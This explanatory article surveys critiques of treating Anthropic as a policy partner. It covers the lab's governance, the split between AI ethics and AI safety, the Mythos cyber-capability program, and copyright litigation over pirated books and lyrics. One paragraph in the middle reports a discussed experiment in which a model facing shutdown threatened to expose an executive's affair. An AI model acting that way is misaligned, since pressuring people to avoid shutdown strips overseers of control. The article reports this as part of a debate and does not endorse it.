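# Why AI ethics, labor and anti-monopoly groups object to treating Anthropic or any other frontier AI lab as a partner

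## Who objects, and what partnership with a lab means

Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Many American campaigns for laws to govern them come out of AI safety, the field and movement concerned mainly with severe or catastrophic harm from advanced AI. Some of these campaigns work with one of the labs, usually Anthropic. They welcome its support for a bill, take its advice or money, or leave it out of their criticism of the industry. Unions, creative workers, opponents of monopoly and people in AI ethics often object to this. AI ethics is the field and movement concerned mainly with present harms such as discrimination, surveillance, exploitation of workers and concentrated power.

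### Anthropic

Former OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in San Francisco in 2021. It makes the Claude models and is a public benefit corporation, a company legally required to weigh more than profit. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its sale of shares, lists what it must balance: stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and a stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

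A Long-Term Benefit Trust of five trustees, with no financial stake, exists to hold the company to that purpose, but its power is limited. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the trust fills three of the seven board seats and shareholders fill another three, in elections where the founders hold 50.1% of the votes. The trust nominates the seventh director, but needs the consent of a committee that the founders will probably control. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that trustees who disagreed with the directors might not be able to remove a majority of them. Other experts pointed out that the company has wide leeway in how it measures its own benefit to society. Anthropic also faces new and large pressure from ordinary investors. Its shares began trading on November 19, 2026, after an offering that raised $81.3 billion, the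 largest in history according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

Anthropic also cites safety to explain its role in politics. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, summarized the reasoning that a company at the front of the field gains influence in Washington and can use it to ask for rules that match the risk. The company has asked for some. In June 2025 Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued publicly against a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reported on a later essay in which Amodei set out principles for legislation and warned against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves. His proposals the same month included mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government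 power to block risky training.

### Five forms of partnership

A campaign can be a lab's partner in several senses, which differ in how much the campaign commits. Much of the disagreement comes from confusing them.

A lab's endorsement of a bill commits a campaign to very little. The lab can endorse the bill without anyone's permission, and the campaign decides only whether to advertise the endorsement. In September 2025, for example, Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a California bill that requires large frontier labs to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It became law the same month.

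A lab that helps draft a bill helps choose the wording of the law. In the most conspicuous recent case, the lab dealt with congressional offices rather than a campaign. In October 2026 *Politico* published a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had written and circulated. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, replied that policymakers had asked what its proposals would look like as a bill, and that the company had shown the text to a small number of offices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quoted the reply and was not satisfied by it. Nor was Hashim, who judged the draft weaker than a bipartisan bill already before Congress. Both write from within AI safety, so distrust of a lab's drafting is not limited to the left. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, described a company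 "long seen as the safety-promoting frontier lab" that was now on the defensive.

Funding creates a closer tie, because a campaign that has hired staff with a lab's money could lose that money. The best-known example is the $20 million that Anthropic gave in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. In a joint program, the group and the lab also work together under a shared name. The American Federation of Teachers does this with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic in an academy that trains teachers to use AI.

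Exempting a lab means leaving it out of the criticism or demands that a campaign directs at other AI companies. It is the hardest form of partnership to document because it involves no signed agreement. The QuitGPT boycott of early 2026 is a possible case. Its organizers asked people to cancel their subscriptions to OpenAI's ChatGPT, partly over political donations by OpenAI's president, and did not call for a boycott of Claude. But a boycott usually needs a single target, so the organizers may not have meant to favor other companies. Exemption still belongs at the top of the scale of commitment, because the campaign gives up some of its freedom to criticize, which is its main asset. Groups don't have to move up the scale in order. A group can take a lab's money and keep attacking it, or exempt a lab that never gave it money.

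### The objectors and what they want from the law

People in AI ethics want companies to answer for what their systems do now, to document the data used to build them, and in some settings not to use the systems at all. Their organizations include the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), the Algorithmic Justice League and the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies. AI Now wants teachers, workers, patients' carers and the communities most affected to drive decisions about where AI is used, including decisions to keep it out.

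Labor's aims are harder to summarize. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* quoted the journalist Brian Merchant, who said that many in the labor movement see AI as the latest automation and surveillance technology that managers use to replace jobs, watch workers and worsen conditions. Unions have fought it mostly through contracts. After the Hollywood strikes of 2023, actors won control over digital replicas of themselves and pay for their use, and studios accepted that they could not use generative AI to replace writers. Unions' aims for federal law are less clear, and Merchant doubted that the head of the AFL-CIO, the main American federation of unions, could say clearly what AI policy the federation wants. Creative workers have a narrower demand, for consent and payment when a company copies their work to train a model.

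Anti-monopoly groups look first at who owns the models, chips and data centers. They want competition law and structural rules to keep a few firms from controlling the market, and a safety law that doesn't address ownership does little to meet their concerns. Those concerns go beyond prices. The Open Markets Institute warned in *Open Markets Demands a People’s AI Action Plan* that unrestrained AI deployment would deepen inequality and threaten free speech, reliable news, clean air and safe water.

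These aims are all compatible with a law against catastrophic risk, but a lab can fully support such a law without giving the objectors anything they asked for.

### How AI ethics and AI safety came apart

In March 2021 the linguists Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major and the computer scientists Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. It makes three objections to the race to build bigger models. First, training uses energy and money, and the people who suffer most from the environmental damage are seldom the ones who benefit. Second, companies collect too much text from the web for anyone to document or check, and that text overrepresents the people who write most online, along with their prejudices. Third, a model strings words together according to how likely they are to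 follow one another, without reference to meaning (hence the parrot), while readers take fluent text as a sign of understanding. The paper urges developers to weigh these problems before building anything, and to put their effort into choosing and documenting data.

Gebru and Mitchell had led Google's ethical AI team. Gebru left in December 2020 because of a dispute with the company over the paper. She says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned. Google fired Mitchell two months later. Gebru later founded DAIR.

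The split became open in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published a letter calling on all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter cited the *Stochastic Parrots* paper in support, but within days the paper's authors published their objections through DAIR. They agreed with a few of the letter's proposals, such as ways to tell synthetic media from real. But they held that its imagined future of powerful digital minds fed the industry's hype and drew attention away from how companies were already exploiting workers, taking data on a massive scale, flooding the world with synthetic text and images, and concentrating power in a few hands. They wanted regulation that would force the companies building these systems to be transparent and hold them accountable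 for the results.

Part of this disagreement is about facts. As Understanding AI noted, some on the left believe that technology companies exaggerate the pace of progress, whereas AI safety advocates see rapid progress as the main reason for alarm. Developments since 2021 have favored the AI safety side on that point, and the comparison of language models to parrots has aged worse than anything else in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots." The paper's complaints about data, labor and power never depended on that comparison. A model that can do a skilled person's work is, if anything, a bigger problem for someone who worries about wages or about the few firms that own such models.

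People can describe Anthropic accurately and still disagree about whether to partner with it, because they disagree about the main danger. Those who think it is catastrophe will value a lab that asks for rules against catastrophe, since such a lab is rare and knows the technology. But if the main danger is the ordinary business of the labs, Anthropic looks like a company asking for rules on everything except its business.

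The division has never been absolute. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, endorsed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. In March 2026 about 200 people joined what Understanding AI called the largest AI safety protest in US history, which included a speech outside Anthropic's headquarters. Michaël Trazzi, the head organizer, wanted to reach employees who had joined Anthropic believing it would expand responsibly. These protesters were pressuring a company they still hoped to persuade, and few union organizers would describe their own aims that way.

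Attempts to bring the two movements together have had mixed results. A British protest in February 2026 paired Pause AI, an AI safety group, with the left-leaning Pull the Plug. Phil Hazelden, a programmer who came because he feared human extinction, complained of a "generic lefty anti-big-tech thing" and felt that the other side was not cooperating. A month later, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to ban the construction of data centers until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation. Sanders spoke of jobs, privacy and human survival together. Merchant thought the talk of survival alienated some on the labor left.

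The broadest attempt is the Pro-Human AI Declaration, whose signatories, according to The Verge, include Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers; Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal; members of SAG-AFTRA; and the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon. Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, invited people to the meeting that led to it. The attendee list is private. So the institute whose letter DAIR attacked in 2023 has since found signatories in the labor movement and among prominent critics of the industry.

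### The People's AI Action Plan

The objectors have also formed their own coalition. On July 22, 2025, the day before the Trump administration released its AI Action Plan, more than 90 organizations launched a People's AI Action Plan in opposition to it. The co-directors of AI Now, Sarah Myers West and Amba Kak, said that Big Tech interests had written the White House plan to advance "AI that's used on us, not by us." The People's AI Action Plan is more a statement of principles than a program. It calls for "public well-being, shared prosperity, a sustainable future, and security for all," and leaves concrete proposals to individual members, who differ on issues from climate to immigration. The coalition has no common bill that a lab could endorse or help draft.

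The coalition's member list, which the AI Now Institute published, includes all three kinds of objector but no AI companies. Its AI ethics groups include DAIR, the Algorithmic Justice League and Data & Society. Its labor groups include the American Federation of Teachers, the Service Employees International Union and the Writers Guild of America East, and its anti-monopoly groups include the Open Markets Institute and the American Economic Liberties Project. Merchant's newsletter, *Blood in the Machine*, is also a member. The coalition formed largely without AI safety groups, and the list omits the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety, probably the two best-known American organizations on catastrophic risk.

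The list is only a rough guide. It has 88 names, fewer than the number in the announcement. It lacks National Nurses United, although the announcement quotes the union's president, and the Open Technology Institute, whose signature New America's *OTI Joins Organizations in Signing onto the People's AI Action Plan* (2025) recorded on the day of the launch. The coalition has also grown to more than 130 organizations, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *People's AI Action Plan*, an entry last modified in March 2026. In October 2026 the AI Now Institute and the media organization More Perfect Union hosted a People's AI Assembly, where New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, urged officials to hold AI companies accountable.

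A member on the list may still work with a lab or back the same bill. The American Federation of Teachers announced its academy with Anthropic and two other companies two weeks before the launch. The political arm of another member, Economic Security California, co-sponsored SB 1047 and SB 53, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53.

The launch statement attacks "Big Tech," the "AI industry" and a "wishlist" of recommendations that the industry had sent to the White House, but it does not name Anthropic or any other AI company as a target. Anthropic had also sent recommendations, so the criticism covers it by implication. The statement also celebrates the Senate's 99–1 vote against the ban on state AI laws, a ban that Amodei had opposed too. Readers could infer that the signatories would refuse to work with Anthropic, but the statement does not say this.

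The other founding documents of the dispute are also arguments about an industry, and none is a declared refusal to cooperate with Anthropic. The *Stochastic Parrots* paper appeared two months before the company was announced, and DAIR's 2023 statement was a response to an open letter. Private refusals may well be more common, since organizations rarely publish the invitations they turn down. When critics single out Anthropic, they are often objecting to something specific it did, such as downloading pirated books, and a writer who sues over that has not ruled out supporting the same bill as the company.

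## The AI ethics argument that a safety-focused lab is still an interested party

Probably the most common objection in AI ethics would apply even to a lab with a spotless record. A lab earns its money by putting AI into use, and the dangers it discusses most are the ones it claims to know how to manage. Its account of the danger influences whom it consults and which harms it treats as serious. So its support for safety rules can't replace independent oversight, however sincere its staff may be. Different critics make different parts of this argument, and some parts are much stronger than others.

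### The commercial interest

A lab's stated mission is little help in deciding whether to trust it. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a report on corporate structure for the AI Now Institute, Lévesque (2026) compares the mission statements of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, all of which promise to benefit humanity. Because the three competitors share this promise, it can't make one of them a safer partner than the others.

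A lab's behavior is more revealing when its mission and the market conflict. Anthropic's best-known safety promise was its responsible scaling policy. In the AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, Sarah Myers West described it as a promise to stop building AI tools whose capabilities outstripped the company's ability to control them. Anthropic has since loosened the policy. AI Now's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* quotes Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, as saying that the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" that no longer served its interests.

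That is a guess about motives, and Anthropic may have sincerely believed that less careful companies would take the lead if it stopped alone. But only a competitor needs that reason, so even if it was Anthropic's reason, competition changed a safety policy.

Timnit Gebru makes a broader complaint about AI research, which she called "corporate-driven and sloppy" in *Timnit Gebru*, a 2026 interview in Scientific American. One of her examples was researchers who test models on their training data. She most wanted research money to come from sources other than corporations and the military. She didn't single out Anthropic, but on her view careful and careless labs present the same problem, because both pay for the research that the public relies on to judge them.

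### The dangers a lab prefers to discuss

Khlaaf also said, in a news story that the AI Now Institute reposted in part, that Anthropic has paid too much attention to possible catastrophes since its first safety policy, and too little to the harm that current systems can do, including ordinary chatbot errors. She has a background in nuclear safety, and the AI Now Institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan* reports that she objected to a filter Anthropic built to stop Claude from helping anyone make a nuclear weapon. She called it "security theater" because the filter has nothing to catch if Claude never saw nuclear secrets in training.

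Alex Hanna, research director at DAIR, and Emily Bender make a similar charge in harsher terms. Just after Anthropic refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, Hanna, Muldowney and Bender (2026) urged readers in *Let's Be Evil* not to glorify the company. They described it as aligned with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose members often rank AI catastrophe among the most important problems. In their account, people in that movement are obsessed with the end of the world and the welfare of AI models, and neglect the people whom AI harms now. They also repeated Gebru's description of the movement as "a dangerous cult rooted in eugenics." That description adds little to the argument that the lab is an interested party, because a rule that makes labs report accidents works the same way whatever philosophy its supporters hold.

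Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) offers an explanation for why a company would advertise that its own product is dangerous. Labs voluntarily publish "system cards", which describe a model's training and failures. These look like the warnings that drug companies must print, but a frightening story in one is free publicity for the model's capabilities. OpenAI's card for GPT-4 told such a story and left out the prompts and interventions of the people involved. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute published a related argument that executives' talk of danger helps keep regulators away and gives large companies more control over the technology. In PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), experts and former government evaluators made a milder criticism, that the two labs were seeking public favor and trying to set the terms of their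 own safety rules.

Talk of runaway machines may also shift blame from people to the machines. In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, an episode of their podcast, Bender and Hanna (2026) discussed a panel on extinction risk hosted by Senator Bernie Sanders. Their guest Nathalie Maréchal, a policy researcher at Northeastern University who was speaking for herself, objected that the panelists treated AI as the decision-maker and left out the people who build it, deploy it and profit from it. One panelist had described an experiment in which a model, facing shutdown, threatened to reveal an executive's affair. Bender attributed the experiment to Anthropic and said it was only interactive fiction.

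The claim that fear is a sales technique is the weakest part of the case. Willison (2026) quoted a reply from Dario Amodei, who agreed that the public has a negative view of AI and called this a big problem. Amodei blamed it on decades of distrust in companies and governments more than on warnings from people like him. If he sees public hostility as a big problem, he isn't obviously profiting from public fear. The warnings may still impress business customers, who may hear "dangerous" as "powerful," but that is speculation.

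Some of the critics also rely on a view of the technology that has proved wrong. In the same episode, Hanna dismissed a panelist's statement that AI was writing almost all of the leading labs' code. Five months later, Anthropic reported in a securities filing that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. This mistake doesn't refute the argument about interests, because a lab can describe a real danger accurately and still have commercial reasons for talking about that danger rather than another.

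### Industry money and the choice of research questions

Research across the field gives some support to the claim that companies favor certain dangers. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that corporate researchers concentrate on work done before a model's release, including testing and alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend), and pay less attention to problems that appear once people use it, such as bias. Companies do study those problems, but that work competes internally with projects that make money more directly. This pattern doesn't quite match the critics' division between future catastrophe and present harm, because better alignment also reduces everyday errors.

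Corporate research also gets far more notice. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compared papers on generative AI from companies and universities between 2020 and March 2025. The companies published fewer papers (3,578) but had disproportionate influence, and their lead in citations was even greater in research on safety and reliability. After controlling for topic, the study estimated that a university paper had at most about a 2% chance of being among the most-cited 1%, while a company paper's chance reached around 9%. Some of this attention is surely deserved, since companies have the largest models and can hire excellent researchers. Even so, if company researchers neglect a subject, the whole field is likely to hear less about it.

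Industry directly funds a smaller share of AI research than the critics' language suggests. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that the industry-funded share of papers at the top AI conferences grew from 0.6% in 1998 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Public and nonprofit bodies funded about 51% of papers on average. But grants are only one kind of tie to industry. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) found a conflict of interest in one of every three peer-reviewed papers in natural language processing, the field that produced today's chatbots. It didn't treat a conflict as a fault in itself, since many researchers work with industry for good pay and access to resources.

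None of these figures shows that money changed a finding. The closest thing to a documented abuse concerns disclosure. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) found that a well-known paper on how governments should use evidence about AI didn't disclose the for-profit ties of five of its seventeen authors, including Meta's vice president of AI research. *Pitfalls* compares the industry's influence on research to that of the tobacco companies, which had an interest in denying risks and delaying action.

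The comparison with tobacco companies fits Anthropic badly, because they said their product was safe, whereas Anthropic says that AI could be catastrophic and asks for rules. Someone who expected the usual industry bias would have to give this admission against interest some weight. A critic could answer that a lab chooses what to admit, and that warning about future superhuman systems makes a company look important, while an admission about workers or biased decisions might get it sued.

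AI ethics critics have seen the same problem with industry money in their own field. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023) cites earlier work that found corporate influence at the field's main conference, on fairness, accountability and transparency, had led to conflicts of interest in peer review. It also cites researchers who describe support for AI ethics as a way for technology firms to improve their image.

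### Who was consulted about Mythos

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system that runs firewalls. Anthropic gave the model to selected organizations rather than releasing it generally, so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. The named participants were Anthropic, ten other companies (among them Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase) and the nonprofit Linux Foundation. More than 40 unnamed organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It was also discussing the model with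 US officials.

Scorah and Petras (2026), co-founders of Back Channel, an alliance for AI accountability, replied two weeks later in *Anthropic Warned Big Companies About Mythos*. They called the warning "laudable, and warranted," and conceded that some other AI companies would probably have just released the model. But they objected that Anthropic had turned to some of the world's most powerful companies, many of which stand to gain from unchecked AI development, and had brought in no accountability organization, civil society group or labor union. They argued that the capabilities that threaten power grids and banks can also threaten elections and livelihoods, and that the people who study those effects had no part in the response.

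Scorah and Petras were slightly unfair about the membership. They described the twelve named participants as technology and finance companies, which overlooks the Linux Foundation. The foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* explained that it joined because the people who maintain open-source software could face a flood of AI-discovered flaws and needed help. But a foundation that supports software projects isn't the kind of watchdog Scorah and Petras had in mind. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organizations, some of them nonprofits, in fields such as water, power and healthcare, but announced no such watchdog among them. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) promised safety testers priority in later rounds and mentioned neither unions nor accountability groups.

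The omission matters less for the technical work than for the decisions around it. Glasswing was mainly a repair program, and it makes sense to run one with the organizations whose software needs repairing. A union would have had little to contribute to a search for flaws in an operating system. But Anthropic also made less technical decisions, such as whether the model was too dangerous to release, what to tell the public and when to widen access. It made them while talking to the government, and it invited other AI companies to "join us in helping to set the standards for the industry." There was no technical reason to leave representatives of workers or the public out of that discussion, so the complaint is a good one here. Anthropic did suggest that an independent body might eventually take over such work, but it described a body that would bring together the private and public sectors,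 with no explicit place for civil society.

People outside the industry wanted different things. The International Civil Society Centre's *An Open Letter from Civil Society Leaders* came from humanitarian, health and anti-trafficking organizations that feared attacks on their systems and wanted investment in their defenses. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* objected to the restricted access, which it said would concentrate power over AI in a few Silicon Valley companies. The AI Now Institute recorded Khlaaf's objection that Anthropic had published no comparison with existing security tools and no rate of false alarms, and that the limited release prevented independent experts from checking its claims.

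Khlaaf was too dismissive when she called the announcement "a marketing post." By June, Glasswing's partners had used Mythos to find more than 10,000 serious flaws. But her point about checking still holds. Anthropic was right about its model, but in April most outsiders had to take its word for it. Opening the model to everyone would have let outsiders check Anthropic's claims, but it would also have given attackers access. Vetted access for independent evaluators would have met most of her objection at much less risk.

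Scorah and Petras also have an interest, since they run an alliance and want funders to pool their money for the kind of work it does. But their interest is far smaller than Anthropic's, and they aren't asking to judge their own product.

### From self-regulation to partnership

The conclusion about oversight has wide support. Khlaaf told The Intercept in September 2026, in remarks the AI Now Institute reproduced, that companies have a conflict of interest when they report the risks of their own products. Her colleague Boyan Milanov told Politico that relying on the industry to regulate itself will "never be reliable enough to replace proper safety." Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the labs, took the Mythos findings seriously. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, he thought the consortium was probably a good thing but still called self-regulation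 "too little, too late."

But all of these are arguments against letting labs regulate themselves. A campaign for a binding law is trying to end self-regulation, so it can agree with all of them and still accept Anthropic's endorsement of the law. Critics need a further argument to show that it should turn the endorsement down.

Maréchal comes closest to supplying it. On the podcast with Bender and Hanna, she said that progressives in Washington were falling for the idea that the enemy of their enemy is their friend. Effective altruists look like allies because they are quarreling with the technology right, and the money they put into fellowships, think tanks and elections makes that conclusion more attractive. Bender and Hanna returned to the theme in *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000* in November 2026, criticizing leading Democrats for deepening their ties with the technology industry and with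 people in AI safety. This is advice against allying with a movement, not a refusal by any organization to deal with Anthropic, and it depends on a judgment about where such alliances lead.

Oversight independent of the lab may not satisfy these critics either. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) reported that in June the US government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Mythos and another model, Fable 5. The government acted independently of Anthropic, but it was responding to a warning from another large technology company, Amazon, about a way around Fable's safeguards. Axios noted that government control can itself mean secretive decisions with little public approval. Scorah and Petras want a role for the public, and a regulator could deny them that as easily as a lab could.

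### What labs know, and when they are right

The most practical reply to this argument is that labs know things nobody else does. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), based on interviews with experts in AI safety and ethics, treats industry involvement as a problem but stresses the value of companies' research talent and their data on how people use AI. Universities can't easily replace either. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* notes that industry produced 90% of notable AI models by 2024. In the case of Mythos, only Anthropic could have given the first warning.

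*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) presents the same fact as alarming, because the companies that hold the data are the ones that regulation might restrict. Both views are right, since lawmakers need what a lab knows and also need a way to check it. That is a good reason to question labs closely and to require them by law to disclose information and admit outside testers, but a much weaker reason to make a lab a partner, because a legal duty to disclose would apply to a hostile lab too.

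An interested party can also be right, as Anthropic was about Mythos. This answers critics who dismiss a warning because of who gave it, but it does not remove the conflict of interest, and people who fully accept the warnings can still object to the company. On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety signed a statement against the company's safety branding. The center's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) quotes the charge that Anthropic warns of self-improving AI escaping human control, "yet races to build it first." The center is devoted to catastrophic risk, and Anthropic's commercial interest is enough to support its objection, without any claim that the danger is hype or that the company emphasizes the wrong harms.

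Finally, the two sides often need the same rules. Outside testing would have addressed much of Khlaaf's complaint about Mythos, and Amodei has proposed making it mandatory. Scorah and Petras want safer channels for whistleblowers, who could report a faulty hiring system as well as a dangerous model. Disagreeing about which harm matters most is a poor reason to oppose such rules.

The overlap is limited, though. Testing a model before release does little for someone who loses a job to it, or whose language it handles badly. A campaign that lets a lab define the danger may win a good law on testing and never address those problems. That part of the ethics argument stands despite all the replies, as does the demand for outside checks. A campaign can accept both points and still welcome Anthropic's endorsement of a law that others will enforce. They are much stronger objections to letting the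 company choose what the law covers, or to sparing it from criticism because one of its warnings proved correct.

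## Copyright: pirated books, song lyrics and the demands of creative workers

Authors object to how Anthropic obtained their books. In June 2025 a federal judge found that the company had violated their rights by building a library of more than 7 million pirated books. Music publishers have since accused it of taking song lyrics from the same sources, and groups of authors, musicians and actors want AI companies to ask permission and pay before they train a model on anyone's work. Anthropic argues in court that it doesn't need permission. A campaign that treats the company as a partner is therefore asking creative workers to ally with their opponent in an ongoing dispute.

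### The four fair-use factors

Anyone who copies a protected work normally needs the owner's permission. Fair use is the US rule that allows some copying without it, and a judge decides whether the rule applies by weighing four factors:

1. **The purpose and character of the use.** Commercial copying counts against the copier. Copying that is "transformative," meaning that it adds something new and important, counts in the copier's favor.
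2. **The nature of the work.** Novels and songs get more protection than factual writing.
3. **The amount copied**, compared with the whole work.
4. **The effect on the market** for the work or on its value, including markets that the owner might enter later.

Judges weigh the factors together and ask whether allowing the copying would serve the purposes of copyright. The second and third factors look bad for AI companies at first sight, because the companies copy whole works, many of them novels or songs. But most of the argument in AI cases is about whether training is transformative and whether it harms the market, as Complete Music Update's *Universal Music has shot itself in the foot over AI fair use* (2026) explains.

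### Bartz v. Anthropic

The thriller novelist Andrea Bartz and the nonfiction writers Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic in 2024. They alleged that Anthropic, which marketed itself as the responsible developer, had "made a mockery of its lofty goals" by using pirated writing (Fortune, 2025).

Anthropic downloaded at least 5 million copies of books from Library Genesis (LibGen) in 2021 and at least 2 million more from Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi) in 2022. Both are shadow libraries, websites that distribute pirated books and papers. Anthropic wanted a permanent central library from which it could pick books for training, and it kept pirated copies even after deciding not to train on them. Dario Amodei had called the lawful alternative a "legal/practice/business slog." The company later changed course and bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned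 the pages.

Judge William Alsup ruled on June 23, 2025, before any trial. He considered the training, the scanning and the pirated library separately, so both sides could claim a victory.

Alsup held that training Claude on the books was fair use. Anthropic had copied them to make a system that writes different text, and the authors had not shown that Claude gave users copies of their work. Every fair use factor except the nature of the works favored the company. The authors also argued that Claude would produce a flood of competing books. Alsup compared this to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well produces competing books.

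Scanning the printed books was also fair use because Anthropic owned those copies and was replacing them with digital files for its own use.

Alsup ruled that the pirated library was not fair use and that every factor went against Anthropic. A company that wants a permanent collection of books would ordinarily buy them, so taking them from a pirate site replaces a sale. He doubted that a later fair use could ever justify pirating a book the company could have bought. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Wins Right to Use Copyrighted Books to Train AI Models* (2025) presents the ruling as a win for the whole industry, because OpenAI and Meta had made the same argument about training. But the ruling left Anthropic facing a trial over the piracy.

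People on each side often quote only half of this. Critics who say a court found training on books to be theft are wrong, and so are defenders who say a court cleared Anthropic. Aparna Sridhar, the company's deputy general counsel, came close to the latter claim in July 2026, when she said that the ruling on training "remains the law today." That ruling is one trial judge's opinion, which other judges are free to reject, and the settlement ended the case before an appeals court could review it.

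Two days after Alsup's ruling, Vince Chhabria, another judge on the US District Court for the Northern District of California, disagreed with part of it. He decided a similar suit, Kadrey v. Meta, in Meta's favor, although Meta had also used shadow libraries, but he warned that training would not be fair use in many circumstances. He found the comparison with schoolchildren unconvincing, because one person with a language model can produce a practically endless supply of competing work. Meta won because the plaintiffs had brought too little evidence of harm from such competition. Chhabria's later *Order Granting Meta's Motion for Partial Summary Judgment*, on a remaining claim, describes the copying as fair use "based on the evidence presented," so someone with better evidence could still win.

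### What $1.5 billion comes to

In July 2025 Alsup allowed the three authors to sue on behalf of the other owners of the pirated books. Anthropic faced a December trial that could have ruined it, and within weeks it agreed to settle for $1.5 billion. Alsup retired, and his successor on the case, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, gave the settlement final approval on July 20, 2026. The plaintiffs' lawyers called it the largest known copyright recovery.

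The settlement covers about 482,000 books, according to ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026), and owners have claimed about 91% of them. The covered books represent only 7% of the copies Anthropic downloaded. Many of the other copies were duplicates, and others lacked the standard book number or timely US copyright registration that the settlement required.

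Statutory damages are a good benchmark for the payment. A copyright owner can claim them for each infringed work without proving any loss. They normally range from $750 to $30,000 per work, but a court can award up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful.

| | Per book | For 482,000 books |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement before lawyers' fees | $3,112 | $1.5 billion |
| Settlement after lawyers' fees | $2,901 | $1.4 billion |
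| Minimum statutory damages | $750 | $362 million |
| Maximum if not willful | $30,000 | $14.5 billion |
| Maximum if willful | $150,000 | $72.3 billion |

The second row subtracts lawyers' fees of roughly $101.5 million, the figure given in Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK*, and ignores smaller costs. The lawyers had asked for $187.5 million, so the judge's reduction left about $178 more for each book. A writer who splits the payment equally with a publisher would get about $1,450.

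So Anthropic paid around four times the legal minimum per book and 2% of the maximum. Claims Journal's *Judge Approves Anthropic's $1.5B Settlement of Copyright Lawsuit* (2026), a Reuters report, puts the potential damages at trial in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Damages that high would require more books than the 482,000 in the settlement, which would come to $72.3 billion at the maximum.

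Some authors objected that the sum was too small or that the settlement wrongly excluded them. Martínez-Olguín answered that complaints about the size weren't "grounded in a realistic assessment" of what a trial might bring. She was probably right, because a jury could have chosen a figure near the bottom of the range, and Anthropic could have spent years appealing a large one. Anthropic would also have needed to buy only one copy of each book, and $2,901 is far more than a publisher earns from that sale.

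The settlement is generous compared with the price of a book, but Anthropic may find it easy to afford, since it equals less than 2% of the $81.3 billion that the company raised in its share offering. Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated files and paid for past copying, but it did not promise to ask authors before training on books that it obtains lawfully. Some authors opted out and are suing separately. Law360's *Anthropic Says Authors' New AI Copyright Claims Fall Flat* reports the company's response that a three-year time limit bars their amended claims.

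### The first lyrics case

The music publishers Universal, Concord and ABKCO filed their first suit, known as Concord I, in October 2023 over the lyrics to 499 songs. Unlike the authors, they could point to copying in Claude's output. They said that when Claude was asked for a song about the death of Buddy Holly, it produced lines from Don McLean's "American Pie."

The early rulings were mixed. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal in music publishers' $3B lyrics suit* reports that in January 2025 the court approved an agreement requiring Anthropic to maintain guardrails against reproducing lyrics. In March Judge Eumi Lee refused the publishers a preliminary injunction, an order that would have restrained the company before trial, because money could compensate for any harm. In October she rejected much of Anthropic's attempt to have the case dismissed.

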